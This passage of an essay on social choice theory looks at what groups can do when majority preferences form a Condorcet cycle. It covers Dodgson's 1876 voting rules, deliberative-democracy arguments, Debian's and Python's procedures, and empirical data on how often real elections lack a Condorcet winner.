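Charles Dodgson, a mathematician at Christ Church, Oxford, wrote his voting rules for a committee that could easily discuss a question again. He was a voting member of the college's Governing Body, and between 1873 and 1876 he wrote three pamphlets on voting for his colleagues, who had to fill academic posts and, at one point, design a belfry.

Green-Armytage's online appendix to *A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis* shows that Dodgson's view of what to do changed as he wrote. In his first pamphlet, he proposed a points system much like the Borda count. In the second, *Suggestions As to the Best Method of Taking Votes* (1874), he looked for an option that beats every other head to head. If there was none, he wrote, this would at least prove that the meeting was "very evenly divided in opinion", and the members could then debate what to do next.

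He was only partly right about the division. In the 300-voter version of the three-voter example, the voters are evenly divided among three rankings, but every contest between two candidates comes out 200 to 100.

### Dodgson's rules of 1876

The third pamphlet set out a full procedure. Under its first three rules, each elector writes down a favourite option, and if no option has more than half the votes, the electors rank the others too. Rules IV to VIII then work as follows:

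- Rule IV: The chairman looks for an option that beats every other one and, if there is one, proposes it to the meeting. If the majorities are "cyclical", the meeting debates again.
- Rule V: If some options lose to every member of the cycle, the chairman proposes striking them out.
- Rule VI: An elector who objects to either proposal can demand a direct vote between a preferred option and the one proposed, or any one member of the cycle. If the objection succeeds because some electors voted against their own written rankings, they must amend their papers, and the process starts again.
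- Rule VII: The chairman announces how many changes of vote each remaining option needs to beat all the others.
- Rule VIII: Electors may alter their papers. If the cycle disappears, the earlier rules apply again. If it remains and nobody will make another change, there is no election.

A change of vote means that one elector swaps two neighbouring options. On the 45 ballots, where all five candidates belong to the Smith set, the chairman would announce these numbers:

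| Candidate | Changes needed | Extra votes required |
|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 2 against C |
| A | 4 | 3 against B, 1 against E |
| C | 10 | 6 against D, 4 against A |
| B | 12 | 7 against C, 5 against E |
| D | 28 | 11 against B, 9 against E, 8 against A |

Theorists now use the name "Dodgson's method" for a completion rule that elects the candidate who needs the fewest changes. Green-Armytage considers the name misleading because Dodgson never proposed that rule. Dodgson did think this candidate had the best claim, but he wanted the electors to hear the numbers and then decide for themselves.

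If two voters elected E by moving E above C, the chairman could not tell why. They might have come to think E was the better candidate, or they might still prefer C but want to avoid a vacancy. The debate would have changed their opinion of the candidates only in the first case.

### The right to object

Dodgson objected to resolving a persistent cycle either by electing the candidate with the most first choices or by eliminating candidates one by one. In one of his examples, with 23 electors and four candidates, the two rules elect different people. One winner would need five changes to the ballots to beat everyone else and the other would need six, while a third candidate would need only one. Ranked pairs, the Schulze method and minimax, which are modern rules for resolving cycles, all elect this third candidate, so they escape his criticism at least in this example.

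Dodgson's main objection also applies to Schulze and Ranked Pairs. The ordinance that governed these elections gave victory to the candidate with "the greatest number of votes". Anyone elected from a cycle has lost to some rival head to head, as the ballots show. An elector who had never agreed to the completion rule could therefore appeal, arguing that the supposed winner did not have the greatest number of votes when paired with that rival. Dodgson concluded that if a cycle remains after all possible discussion, the electors should elect nobody.

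One reply is that the electors can agree on a rule beforehand. Dodgson allowed for this by limiting his objection to electors who had not consented. His argument also depended on the wording of one ordinance. An organisation that writes its own constitution can define the winner as it likes, as Debian does, and a member who dislikes the outcome then has no such ground for appeal.

Rule VI points to a better argument. Under that rule, nobody can be elected if a majority prefers a particular rival and is willing to vote for that rival openly. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) describes this kind of power in assemblies where citizens vote on the laws themselves. If each law needs majority consent, any majority can block any proposal, whether or not preferences form a cycle, and nobody needs to work out what "the people" want. A completion rule removes this power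 exactly when majorities conflict. Once ranked pairs has elected A from the 45 ballots, the 25 voters who prefer B cannot block the result.

In a cycle, however, each candidate faces a majority that could block them, so an assembly that lets majorities do so may never decide anything. But Ingham distinguishes cyclic preferences from a process in which a group adopts one option after another until it returns to the first, and the preferences do not imply the process. A majority that could overturn a decision may leave it alone, perhaps because its members think the result is good enough or are tired of meetings.

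### Riker's challenge and the reply to it

Supporters of revotes also argue that when ballots produce a cycle, there is no settled majority will for a completion rule to find. William Riker held the same view in 1982 but drew a very different conclusion from it.

*The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (Mackie, 2009) sets out Riker's reasoning. The result of a vote can depend on the order of voting, the choice of rule and whether voters report their preferences honestly, so nobody can infer from it what the voters wanted. In a passage that Ingham quotes, Riker compared such voters to people who "speak in meaningless tongues". He thought elections were still useful for removing bad officials, but not for finding out what the people want. On this view, a second vote would be no more meaningful than the first.

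The political philosopher David Miller (1992) replied that this problem mainly affects one conception of democracy, in which voting adds up people's existing preferences. If democracy is instead a process of open discussion that aims at an agreed judgment, preferences can change before the vote. He argued that discussion tends to make them single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the candidates can be placed on one line so that each voter likes them less the further they lie, in either direction, from that voter's favourite.

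Single-peaked preferences cannot produce a cycle if the number of voters is odd. When the voters are arranged along the line by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats any candidate further to the right, because the middle voter and everyone to the left prefer it and together form a majority. The same reasoning applies to candidates further to the left, so the middle voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner.

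Ingham has an example that shows what discussion would need to change. A country is at war and can escalate, carry on as it is, or end the war. Its citizens fall into three groups, any two of which form a majority:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | escalate | end the war | carry on |
| Doves | end the war | carry on | escalate |
| Centrists | carry on | escalate | end the war |

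Escalating beats ending the war, ending the war beats carrying on, and carrying on beats escalating. The natural order of the options is a line from ending the war, through carrying on, to escalating. The doves' and centrists' rankings fit this line, but the all-or-nothing group's ranking does not, because its members prefer both extremes to the middle. If a debate persuaded them that carrying on was at least better than ending the war, everyone's ranking would fit the line and carrying on would win.

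In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003), Dryzek and List developed this idea into a general answer to Riker. They accepted the theorems he relied on, but took them to show that democracy "must have a deliberative aspect", because discussion can create the conditions in which voting produces a coherent result. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017), List describes how this might happen. First, the group identifies one issue that underlies the disagreement, such as a trade-off between the economy and the environment. It then agrees on where each option lies on that issue. Finally, each person settles on a favourite position and prefers options closer to it. People can still disagree strongly about which option is best, as long as they agree on what the disagreement is about, which List calls a "meta-consensus".

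List reports that Riker had already agreed that there would be no cycle if discussion gave voters a shared view of the issue, but expected this to happen only on minor issues. Their disagreement is thus largely about how often debate has this effect, which experiments can test. Mackie similarly objects that debate may not reduce cycles enough, and that other things may reduce them just as well.

There are also theoretical reasons for doubt. Ingham notes that even if voters agree on which issues matter, cycles remain possible when there are two or more such issues. Voters have to agree that only one issue matters, and Ingham finds it mysterious why discussion would bring that about. List cites the political theorist David van Mill's related worry that a discussion open to everyone may leave people with preferences that still form cycles. A good debate might even produce a cycle by raising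 a consideration that nobody had thought of.

In the war example, the centrists or the doves could also end the cycle by reversing their second and third choices, as the all-or-nothing group could. Ending the war would win if the centrists switched, and escalating would win if the doves did. In each case, the group that changes its mind gets the option it originally ranked last. Members who were honestly persuaded would not object, but anyone who foresaw the result would have a reason to resist persuasion. Whoever leads the debate can also influence the result by choosing which group's view to question.

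Even if the theory is right, it mainly supports discussion before voting. An organisation with a completion rule can hold a long debate before its only vote and get whatever benefit debate brings. Miller also suggests that a group which deliberates could vary its decision rule to suit the issue. This is compatible with a completion rule as long as the group chooses the rule before it sees the ballots. Supporters of a second vote need to show that debate after the count can achieve something that debate before it could not.

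### What voters learn from the count

The main difference is that voters have now seen the head-to-head results. Before the first vote, the 45 voters had ten pairs of candidates to discuss and little idea which pairs mattered. Now they know that only C beat E and that D has little chance, so they can spend the evening on C and E instead of going over all ten pairs again.

The counts show where opinion is divided but not why. The 24 people who prefer C to E may have different reasons, and some of those reasons may be based on a mistake that E could correct in five minutes. A completion rule can't detect this, because rankings don't include reasons. But the voters may have understood C and E perfectly well the first time, since well-informed voters can also be closely divided.

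Candidates can also respond to the count by withdrawing, but this settles a cycle only if the right candidate is willing to withdraw. On the 45 ballots, only C's withdrawal would produce a Condorcet winner, E. But all 12 voters who put C first prefer A to E. If C agrees with them, C has little reason to withdraw in E's favour, especially if the organisation would otherwise use ranked pairs and elect A.

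Supporters of proposals can amend or merge them, which gives them more options than supporters of candidates have. Accurate Democracy's *Voting Cycles*, a guide on an advocacy website, suggests that by-laws could send a cycle to further discussion and vote trading, or let the meeting divide the motion into parts. Suppose a club is stuck in a cycle among a new roof, a new kitchen and lower fees. After seeing the counts, the members might find that most of them would accept a cheaper roof repair and a small cut in fees. A completion rule could not choose that option because it was not on the ballot.

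This is probably the best practical argument for a second vote, but new options can also make matters worse. Suppose three members divide a sum of money by majority vote and each wants as much as possible. Whatever the division, two of them can gain by taking money from the third, so each amendment creates a majority for another. The club's compromise is more promising if it meets needs that members share than if it only moves money from one group to another.

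A well-prepared first vote reduces the need for such repairs. In Debian's *General Resolution* (2021) on its voting process, the developer Wouter Verhelst argued that a ballot should contain all the relevant options, so that nobody can question the result because one was missing. To achieve this, he wanted to allow the discussion before the vote to be extended. However, people may not realise that a compromise is relevant until they see that none of the original proposals can beat all the others.

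### Accepting the result

Supporters of revotes expect people to accept a decision more readily if they have helped to settle it. A completion rule picks the winner by calculation, while a second debate gives the losers another chance to persuade the others and may lead to a winner who beats every other candidate.

Patty and Penn (2015) offer some support for this in *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, arguing that when there is no unambiguous best option, a democratic procedure has to justify its outcome without calling it the will of the people. They also point out that anyone who wants a rule to break cycles must say which one, or at least how the group should choose it. A vote on whether to adopt ranked pairs, the Schulze method or minimax could itself end in a cycle.

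But a completion rule can come with reasons too. Defenders of ranked pairs can answer each of the winner's defeats with a chain of majorities, and an organisation can debate the rule's merits before adopting it. A revote also needs rules about who may vote, how long the debate lasts and whether new candidates may enter, and the members need to settle these before the first vote too.

A second vote can also create new grievances. If E would have won the first vote under the Schulze method but loses the second, E's supporters may feel that the organisation kept voting until it got a different answer. Dodgson himself later doubted that speeches made much difference. In *The Proctorial Cycle* (1885), a pamphlet about an unrelated university vote, he wrote that members "come with their minds already made up" and listen to the debate with impatience. He was describing a larger body than a college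 committee, but his remark still casts some doubt on a procedure that relies on further debate.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller gave a different account of why losers accept defeat. According to Mackie, Miller argued in 1983 that cycles help keep democracies stable because people who lose a vote today can hope to win on the same issue later. That would be a reason to keep a question open to future votes, but not necessarily to vote again at once. Mackie doubts Miller's argument. He thinks losers could gain from such reversals only through arbitrary results that a majority opposed, which would cause more dissatisfaction than they prevented.

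### What happens in the meantime

A revote has a drawback even if everyone enjoys the discussion, because the existing arrangement continues until the voters decide. In the war example, two of the three groups would rather end the war than carry on, but if the cycle sends them back to debate, the country keeps fighting. The status quo, which is one of the three options in the cycle, has in effect won for the time being, without any argument for preferring it to the other two.

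Supporters of revotes can answer that this option has at least as good a claim as the others, since a majority opposes each of them. They can add that a delay is easier to reverse than many decisions. That argument is reasonable when the decision is whether to demolish a building, but not when a deadline will pass before the next meeting. Delaying also gives people who like the existing arrangement a reason to prolong the debate.

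How much this matters depends on the organisation. Green-Armytage suggests that Dodgson was content to elect no one because a committee can always return to the question at its next meeting. Condorcet, too, stated his rule for assemblies that were "forced to elect". In 2018 the developers of the programming language Python adopted a revote rule for choosing how to govern their project, a decision that could wait. A public election usually has to fill the office by a certain date, so Green-Armytage's version of Dodgson's procedure eventually eliminates candidates.

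### Letting voters ask for more debate

A cycle does not show that the voters want more discussion. Each of the 45 voters might prefer their fourth choice to another month of meetings, and their ballots would not show it. An organisation can find out by adding a default option to the ballot, such as "further discussion" or "none of the above", which lets voters ask for no decision now.

Suppose the three voters in the cycle among X, Y and Z can also rank "no decision". If they all rank it second, it beats each candidate by two votes to one and is the Condorcet winner. If they all rank it third or last, it loses to every candidate. The cycle among X, Y and Z is the same in both cases, so the rankings of the candidates alone don't show whether a majority would rather wait than accept any particular one.

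Dodgson wanted electors to treat "no Election" exactly like a candidate, and he gave good reasons for not voting on it separately. Suppose an elector would accept A or B but would rather leave the post empty than appoint C. If the meeting first votes on whether to hold an election at all, this elector cannot vote sensibly without knowing who would win. If the meeting instead chooses C and then votes on whether to appoint C or nobody, the elector will vote for nobody. The appointment may then fail, and C's supporters could fairly complain that they would have taken A if they had known. A ranking avoids both problems because the elector can place "no Election" below A and B but above C.

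However, Dodgson did not apply this principle consistently. Suppose every elector ranks "no Election" last and the candidates form a cycle. Under Rule V, the meeting would strike out "no Election" because it loses to every candidate. But under Rule VIII, if nobody then changes a paper, there is no election, which is the outcome every elector ranked last. Dodgson could defend this on legal grounds, and the prospect of a vacancy might encourage some electors to compromise, but it is hard to say that the result respects what they wrote on their papers.

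Debian gives the default option a different role. The count first removes every option that fails to beat the default, so the default wins only if no other option remains, and it can never be part of a cycle the count has to resolve. To remain, an option also needs a minimum number of voters to rank it above the default. That minimum was 48 when Debian had 1,021 developers.

Suppose X beats Y, Y beats the default of no decision, and the default beats X. Under Dodgson's rules this is a cycle, and the meeting would debate again. Under Debian's rules, X drops out and Y wins. X's supporters can object that a majority preferred X to Y, but a majority also preferred no decision to X. If X, Y and Z all beat the default and form a cycle among themselves, Debian uses the Schulze method to choose one of them. Debian's voters can still ask for no decision, but a cycle alone does not lead to that outcome.

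The wording of the default option also matters. Debian's general resolutions used to offer "further discussion", and the 2021 resolution replaced it with "none of the above". The developer Russ Allbery, who proposed the change, argued that the old wording implied more than a rejection of the other options, which could discourage people from ranking it above proposals they disliked. Someone who wanted to reject every proposal and hear no more about the subject had no suitable option. Both versions of the resolution on the ballot included the change, and they beat "further discussion" by 180 votes to 24 and 188 to 17.

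The new wording makes rejection easier to express, but a win for "none of the above" no longer shows that voters want to keep talking, so the organisation has to say separately what happens next. Debian's rules for electing its Project Leader require the whole procedure to be repeated if "none of the above" wins, "many times if necessary". Each attempt includes a week for nominations, three weeks of campaigning and two weeks of voting, so new candidates can come forward. If there is no leader in the meantime, the Project Secretary and the Chair of the Technical Committee can act together on decisions they consider imperative.

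Even with a default option, voters cannot express every opinion about cycles. A voter may be glad to accept A if A beats everyone, but prefer another debate if A can win only through a completion rule. Voters cannot show this on the ballot, because they can rank the default in only one place. An organisation could separately ask voters whether to hold a second vote if no candidate beats all the others. Some voters would find this hard to answer without knowing which candidates were in the cycle, as Dodgson's elector did. But the question itself could not produce a cycle, because it would have only two possible answers.

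## How often cycles occur and what causes them

A revote rule adds almost no work for an organisation until a vote fails to produce a Condorcet winner. A club that votes ten times a year will hold an extra ballot about once a decade if that happens in one vote out of a hundred. At one vote out of four, it will hold two or three extra ballots a year, and some decisions may never get made. The rate also matters to supporters of completion rules because it limits how often the choice of rule can affect the result.

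### If every ranking were equally likely

Theorists often start by assuming that each voter picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. *Three Empirical Analyses of Voting* (Song, 2022) gives the results for three candidates. Three voters can cast 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 different sets of ballots. Six of these sets contain one each of the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY, which produce a cycle, and another six produce a cycle in the opposite direction. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12 in 216, or 5.6 per cent. It rises to 7.8 per cent with nine voters and approaches 8.8 per cent as the electorate grows.

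That limit follows from a short calculation. In a large electorate, X's margins over Y and over Z behave like two normally distributed quantities that average zero. A voter who ranks X first or last, as two thirds do, affects both margins in the same direction. The other third raise one and lower the other, so the correlation is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The probability that both margins are positive is then

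1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304.

Any of the three candidates could win both contests, so the chance of a Condorcet winner is three times the chance for a single candidate, or 91.2 per cent. With seven candidates, a Condorcet winner has to win six contests, and the chance drops to about 63 per cent. According to *Condorcet cycles*, a page on rangevoting.org, a cycle at the top becomes practically certain as the number of candidates grows.

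These figures are for odd numbers of voters. Song's figures for even numbers are much higher (37.5 per cent with four voters and 25.8 per cent with ten) because they include loops that contain a tied contest.

### Why real voters produce fewer cycles

In the random model, no candidate is more popular than any other, so chance alone decides every contest. Real candidates differ in appeal, and in a large electorate those differences outweigh chance. Song describes a "spatial" model in which voters cluster around a central position on the issues and prefer candidates close to their own views. As the electorate grows, the candidate nearer the centre almost always wins each contest, and the chance of a cycle falls to zero.

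A cycle also needs an unusual pattern of rankings. Suppose every ranking is complete, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. More than half the voters then rank X above Y, but fewer than half rank X above Z. Only ZXY voters rank X above Y but below Z, and only YXZ voters rank X above Z but below Y. So ZXY must have more supporters than its reverse, YXZ. By the same argument, XYZ must have more than ZYX, and YZX more than XZY.

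Now suppose that most people see X as left-wing, Y as centrist and Z as right-wing. YXZ is an ordinary ranking for someone just left of centre, whereas ZXY is odd because it puts both extremes ahead of the centrist. The cycle can occur only if more people hold ZXY than YXZ. A cycle in the other direction would require XZY, which also puts the centrist last, to outnumber YZX. Preferences therefore don't have to be perfectly single-peaked to prevent a cycle, as long as rankings that put the centrist last are fairly rare.

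*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) found this pattern in surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left–right scale, and ranked centrist parties last less often than parties on either side. After the Dutch election of 2017, for example, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents ranked the centrist party D66 below both the conservative VVD and the left-wing GroenLinks.

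### What ballots and surveys show

For a long time, researchers could not agree on how common cycles are. In *Condorcet's Paradox*, Gehrlein (2006) concluded from earlier studies that they did not seem widespread but had clearly occurred. In a 2014 survey of the literature, Adrian Van Deemen still considered their practical relevance unsettled, which Barbaro and Kurella attribute largely to a lack of reliable data.

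Much more data is now available. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, a paper that proposes a new completion rule, looked for Condorcet winners in four large collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Elections | No Condorcet winner | Share | Average number of candidates | Average number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 | 0.4% | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% | 7 | 5,125 |
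| Australia | 328 | 0 | 0% | 6 | 48,475 |
| CIVS online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 | 26.4% | 9* | 33* |

*Only for polls with a Condorcet winner.

Of the 1,936 elections in the first three collections, 16 had no Condorcet winner, or about 0.8 per cent. If voters ranked seven candidates (the Scottish average) at random, about 37 per cent of elections would have no Condorcet winner, compared with the actual 1.3 per cent. An earlier study, *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023), found a similar rate, 13 in 1,171.

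Most of the Scottish elections chose several councillors at once, so they are an imperfect guide to contests for a single post. Minimax ends in a tie in two of the 14 cases, so some of these cases may also involve a tied contest. In the other 14 of the 16 elections without a Condorcet winner, minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all elect the same candidate. The sample is small, but it suggests that the choice among these three rules rarely matters in public elections.

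Surveys of national politics show even fewer cycles. Barbaro and Kurella turned respondents' ratings of parties and candidates into rankings and found no cycle in 212 parliamentary elections and one in 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they adjusted for groups under-represented in the sample. In German surveys that asked people to rate politicians, Song found 206 cycles in 181,579 sets of three politicians, about one in 881. However, *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports a cycle in a poll about whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister, so a large population can produce one.

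The survey results may not apply to a club. Voters can place national parties on a familiar left–right scale, but club members choosing between a new roof, a new kitchen and lower fees may have no such scale.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* covers a more varied set of rankings, including results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France. It found that in 86 per cent of cases one candidate beat every other. In another 8 per cent, at least one candidate lost no contests but tied one or more. In the remaining 6 per cent, every candidate lost to another, so there was a cycle. For rankings of cities, that share was 35 per cent. Races and city rankings are poor substitutes for voters, but they show that cycles are not always rare.

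### The Electoral Reform Society figure

People who discuss voting rules often say that cycles occur in "less than 1.5 per cent" of real elections with 21 or more voters. The figure appears on Accurate Democracy's website, and the Python developers repeated it in their voting rules in 2018. In their online discussion, *Python Governance Electoral System*, one participant quoted the sentence behind the figure, which reports 101 cycles among 6,794 elections from the Electoral Reform Society, a British organisation. The sentence puts the rate at 1.45 per cent, but 101 out of 6,794 is 1.49 per cent.

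The sentence probably comes from Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann, who analysed the society's ballots in several papers. But the public archive of those ballots, PrefLib's *Electoral Reform Society (ERS) Data* (2013), contains only 87 elections, so the 6,794 "elections" are probably sets of three candidates taken from far fewer real elections. An election with ten candidates contains 120 such sets, and a cycle in one of them may not affect who wins. If this is right, the figure does not measure how often an organisation would lack a Condorcet winner.

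### Minneapolis and Oakland

Both American elections without a Condorcet winner took place recently. In 2021, Ward 2 of Minneapolis elected a city council member from five candidates, three of whom formed a cycle. In 2022, a cycle included all three official candidates for a seat on Oakland's school board. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, and McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, give the counts:

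| Election | Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Arab over Gordon | 4,324–4,098 | 226 |
| Minneapolis | Gordon over Worlobah | 3,708–3,635 | 73 |
| Minneapolis | Worlobah over Arab | 4,056–4,037 | 19 |
| Oakland | Resnick over Manigo | 12,352–11,753 | 599 |
| Oakland | Hutchinson over Resnick | 12,421–12,165 | 256 |
| Oakland | Manigo over Hutchinson | 11,370–11,322 | 48 |

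Todd and Volić report slightly different margins (225, 73 and 15 in Minneapolis, and 557, 299 and 46 in Oakland), perhaps because they treated irregular ballots differently. They find the same cycles, as does *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025).

Neither city had to resolve its cycle, because both used instant-runoff voting, which elected Worlobah in Minneapolis and Hutchinson in Oakland. (Oakland first declared Resnick the winner because of a wrong software setting.) Minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method would also have elected Hutchinson. In Minneapolis, all three would elect Arab if they measure a defeat by its margin, because Arab lost by only 19 votes. If they measure it by the number of votes for the winning side, as Debian does, Worlobah wins, because the weakest defeat is Worlobah's loss to Gordon, in which 3,708 voters preferred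 Gordon. An organisation that lets voters leave candidates unranked should therefore choose carefully both its voting rule and how it measures defeats.

### Near-ties and missing rankings

A very small number of voters could have ended either cycle by changing their rankings. If 10 of the roughly 8,900 Minneapolis voters had moved Arab above Worlobah, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. If 37 had instead moved Worlobah above Gordon, Worlobah would have been the Condorcet winner. In Oakland, 25 of about 26,400 voters could have made Hutchinson the Condorcet winner by moving Hutchinson above Manigo.

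A second vote could easily have broken either cycle even if nobody had changed their mind, because a slightly different group of people would have voted. The organisation would then have had a Condorcet winner partly by luck, whereas supporters of further debate want the debate to produce one.

About 30 per cent of voters in Oakland and 32 per cent in Minneapolis also ranked only one of the three candidates in the cycle. Without their ballots, both cycles disappear. Among Oakland voters who ranked at least two candidates, Manigo beats Hutchinson by 9,524 to 8,995 and Resnick by 9,907 to 8,612. Among Minneapolis voters who ranked at least two of the three leaders, Worlobah beats Gordon by 3,143 to 2,886 and Arab by 3,564 to 2,465.

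Ballots with one choice should still count, since they support that candidate against both of the others. But the 3,740 people in Oakland who ranked only Resnick gave no opinion on Manigo versus Hutchinson, who finished 48 votes apart. They may have had no preference or not bothered to state one. Minneapolis let voters rank only three of the five candidates, and McCune points out that the cycle might have disappeared if voters could have ranked all five.

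However, close contests rarely produce a cycle on their own. In Barbaro and Kurella's Dutch data, the VVD beat GroenLinks by 376 to 368 and lost to D66 by 342 to 327. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But the only strict ranking that favors both reversals is GroenLinks, VVD, D66, and just 50 of the 938 respondents held it. Most other respondents whose rankings favored one reversal either opposed the other or had no effect on it. To allow for sampling error, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 random samples from the responses for each election. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the samples contained a cycle.

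### Disagreement about more than one thing

Disagreement about several issues makes cycles possible but not common. Barbaro and Kurella estimated that describing voters' ratings required two underlying dimensions in 34 per cent of elections and three in 49 per cent, yet cycles were almost absent. This may be because one dimension matters much more than the others, or because voters' differences still leave one candidate broadly acceptable.

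The Minneapolis and Oakland ballots fit a line less well than the Dutch responses. With three candidates, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle candidate last. About 80 per cent of the Dutch respondents had rankings that fitted the line. Among voters in Minneapolis and Oakland who ranked at least two of the three candidates, only about 72 and 71 per cent had rankings that fitted, even with the middle candidate chosen to maximise the fit. Random rankings would give 67 per cent.

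The Minneapolis cycle consisted of a Green, a Democratic Socialist and a member of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, so a left–right scale may not have separated them clearly. The Oakland candidates had no party labels. Voters may have judged them on several issues, or many may have known little about them and ranked them almost arbitrarily. The second explanation is closer to Condorcet's view that cycles result from mistaken judgments, but which one is correct cannot be determined from the ballots alone.

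Cycles can also occur in votes on proposals. Electowiki's *Condorcet paradox* cites the Norwegian parliament's choice of a site for Oslo's airport. The committee that later investigated the decision thought there had probably been a cycle and that the order of voting had probably determined the result. Members might have disagreed about more than one issue, since a choice of site can involve cost, noise, travel time and regional interests, but a cycle would not prove that they did.

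### Insincere rankings

Voters can also create a cycle deliberately by burying a strong rival. The ballots cannot show who did this, because a buried candidate looks the same as one the voter dislikes.

The low rates in public elections are weak evidence about this cause because the American and Scottish elections did not use Condorcet methods. Under instant-runoff voting, for example, a voter's lower choices count only after the higher ones are eliminated, so burying a rival does not help a favourite who is still in the race. Survey respondents had even less reason to misstate their views, since their answers did not elect anyone. The figures therefore suggest how often sincere voters produce cycles, but cycles might be more frequent in a Condorcet election if voters tried to exploit its completion rule.

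The CIVS polls use Condorcet rules, and many lack a Condorcet winner. But they differ from public elections in size, number of choices and subject, so nobody can attribute their higher rate to tactical voting without knowing the voters' true preferences.

### Small bodies with many candidates

The Python developers had fewer than 100 eligible voters and an unusually large number of serious proposals. Tim Peters, one of the developers, doubted that the 1.5 per cent figure applied to them and ran a simulation, which he reported in *Python Governance Electoral System*. Each simulated voter chose a complete ranking at random:

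| Voters | Candidates | Elections with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | slightly under half |
| 99 or 101 | 7 | about 63% |
| 21 | 3 | about 92% |

Most of the extra risk of having no Condorcet winner comes from the number of candidates, since a potential winner must beat each additional candidate too. A Condorcet winner is less likely with 100 voters than with 99 or 101 because pairwise contests can tie when the number of voters is even.

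Peters called the figure of under half a worst case, because real voters' opinions would be more alike than random rankings. He still expected a Condorcet winner, but thought the developers had "grossly overestimated" the odds of getting one on the first attempt.

He also wrote that the chances get worse with fewer voters. For ties, this is clearly right. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either candidate, a contest is tied about 8 per cent of the time with 100 voters and 25 per cent with ten. But when rankings are random, cycles themselves are not more common in small groups, as Song's figures for odd numbers of voters show. Small groups are at greater risk because they may not reflect wider opinion. If 55 per cent of a club's members prefer X to Y, a committee of nine members chosen at random will prefer Y about 38 per cent of the time. With 1,001 members chosen at random, that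 would happen less than one time in a thousand. A small committee can therefore have a cycle even when the membership as a whole does not.

This risk seems real, since 26 per cent of the CIVS polls had no Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić count ties and cycles together and do not divide the polls by size, so the figure is not an estimate for any particular committee. A committee that adopts a revote rule can reduce the risk by agreeing on a shorter list of candidates before the first vote and, where possible, having an odd number of voters.

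## Whether deliberation removes cycles

A revote makes most sense if the debate before it can turn a cycle into a clear win for one candidate. Most groups have a Condorcet winner anyway, so finding one after a debate is weak evidence that the debate removed a cycle. To remove a cycle, the debate has to change the rankings that produced it without creating another.

### Black's theorem

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the middle voter's favourite wins when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Suppose nine club members can keep their old hall as it is, repair it or build a new one, and all of them see this as a question of how much to spend:

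| Number of members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | keep, repair, build |
| 2 | repair, build, keep |
| 3 | build, repair, keep |

The options lie on a line from the cheapest to the most expensive. When the nine members are sorted along this line by their favourite option, the fifth wants to repair the hall. Repairing beats keeping the hall as it is by 5 to 4, because everyone who wants to build a new one would rather repair than do nothing. It beats building by 6 to 3, because everyone who wants to keep the hall would rather repair it than replace it. Repairing therefore wins even though only two members rank it first. If one of the three who want to build leaves the club, repairing and keeping tie at 4 to 4. There is still no cycle, but the possibility of such ties is why the theorem needs an odd number of voters.

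Suppose those three members decide that a repair would use up the building fund, and rank it last. Keeping then beats repairing by 7 to 2, repairing still beats building by 6 to 3, and building still beats keeping by 5 to 4. The club now has a cycle, although nobody has changed their favourite. Debate could create this cycle by giving the three members the idea about the fund, or remove it by changing their minds back.

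### Agreeing on what the question is

The main theory of how debate helps is that it gives people a shared view of what they disagree about, which List calls a meta-consensus (also known as meta-agreement). *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a choice among coal, natural gas and wind power. Coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Once the participants have learned this, someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind first and coal last, and someone who cares most about cost does the opposite. They still disagree about which option is best, but they agree on how the options line up from coal to gas to wind, and that agreement is enough to prevent a cycle.

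Voters' rankings can also come to fit a single line of options with much less thought. If politicians already agree on the order of the options along that line, voters may copy the rankings of the politicians they support. Copying would prevent a cycle just as well, but it would not reflect the considered judgment that supporters of debate hope for.

### Measuring closeness to single-peakedness

Large groups almost never have perfectly single-peaked preferences, so researchers measure how close they come. They try every order of the candidates along a line, count the voters whose rankings fit each order, and report the largest count as a share of all voters.

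The minimum share depends on the number of candidates. Each line fits 2^(k − 1) of the k! possible strict rankings of k candidates, and the best line fits at least as large a share of voters as the average line. The share is therefore at least two thirds for three candidates, one third for four and 13 per cent for five. A share of 70 per cent is close to the minimum with three candidates but high with five.

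In a million sets of rankings that List and colleagues generated at random, a Condorcet winner was more likely when a larger share of voters fit a single line. But even a very high share does not rule out a cycle. Suppose 50 voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z, another 50 rank them Y, Z, X, and one ranks them Z, X, Y. All but one of the 101 voters fit the line X, Y, Z, yet X beats Y by 51 to 50, Y beats Z by 100 to 1, and Z beats X by 51 to 50.

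### What happened in the Deliberative Polls

List and colleagues tested the theory with data from nine Deliberative Polls in Texas, Connecticut, Britain and Australia, each with 132 to 343 participants. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing material and invite them to a weekend of discussion. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question panels of experts, and then answer the original questions again.

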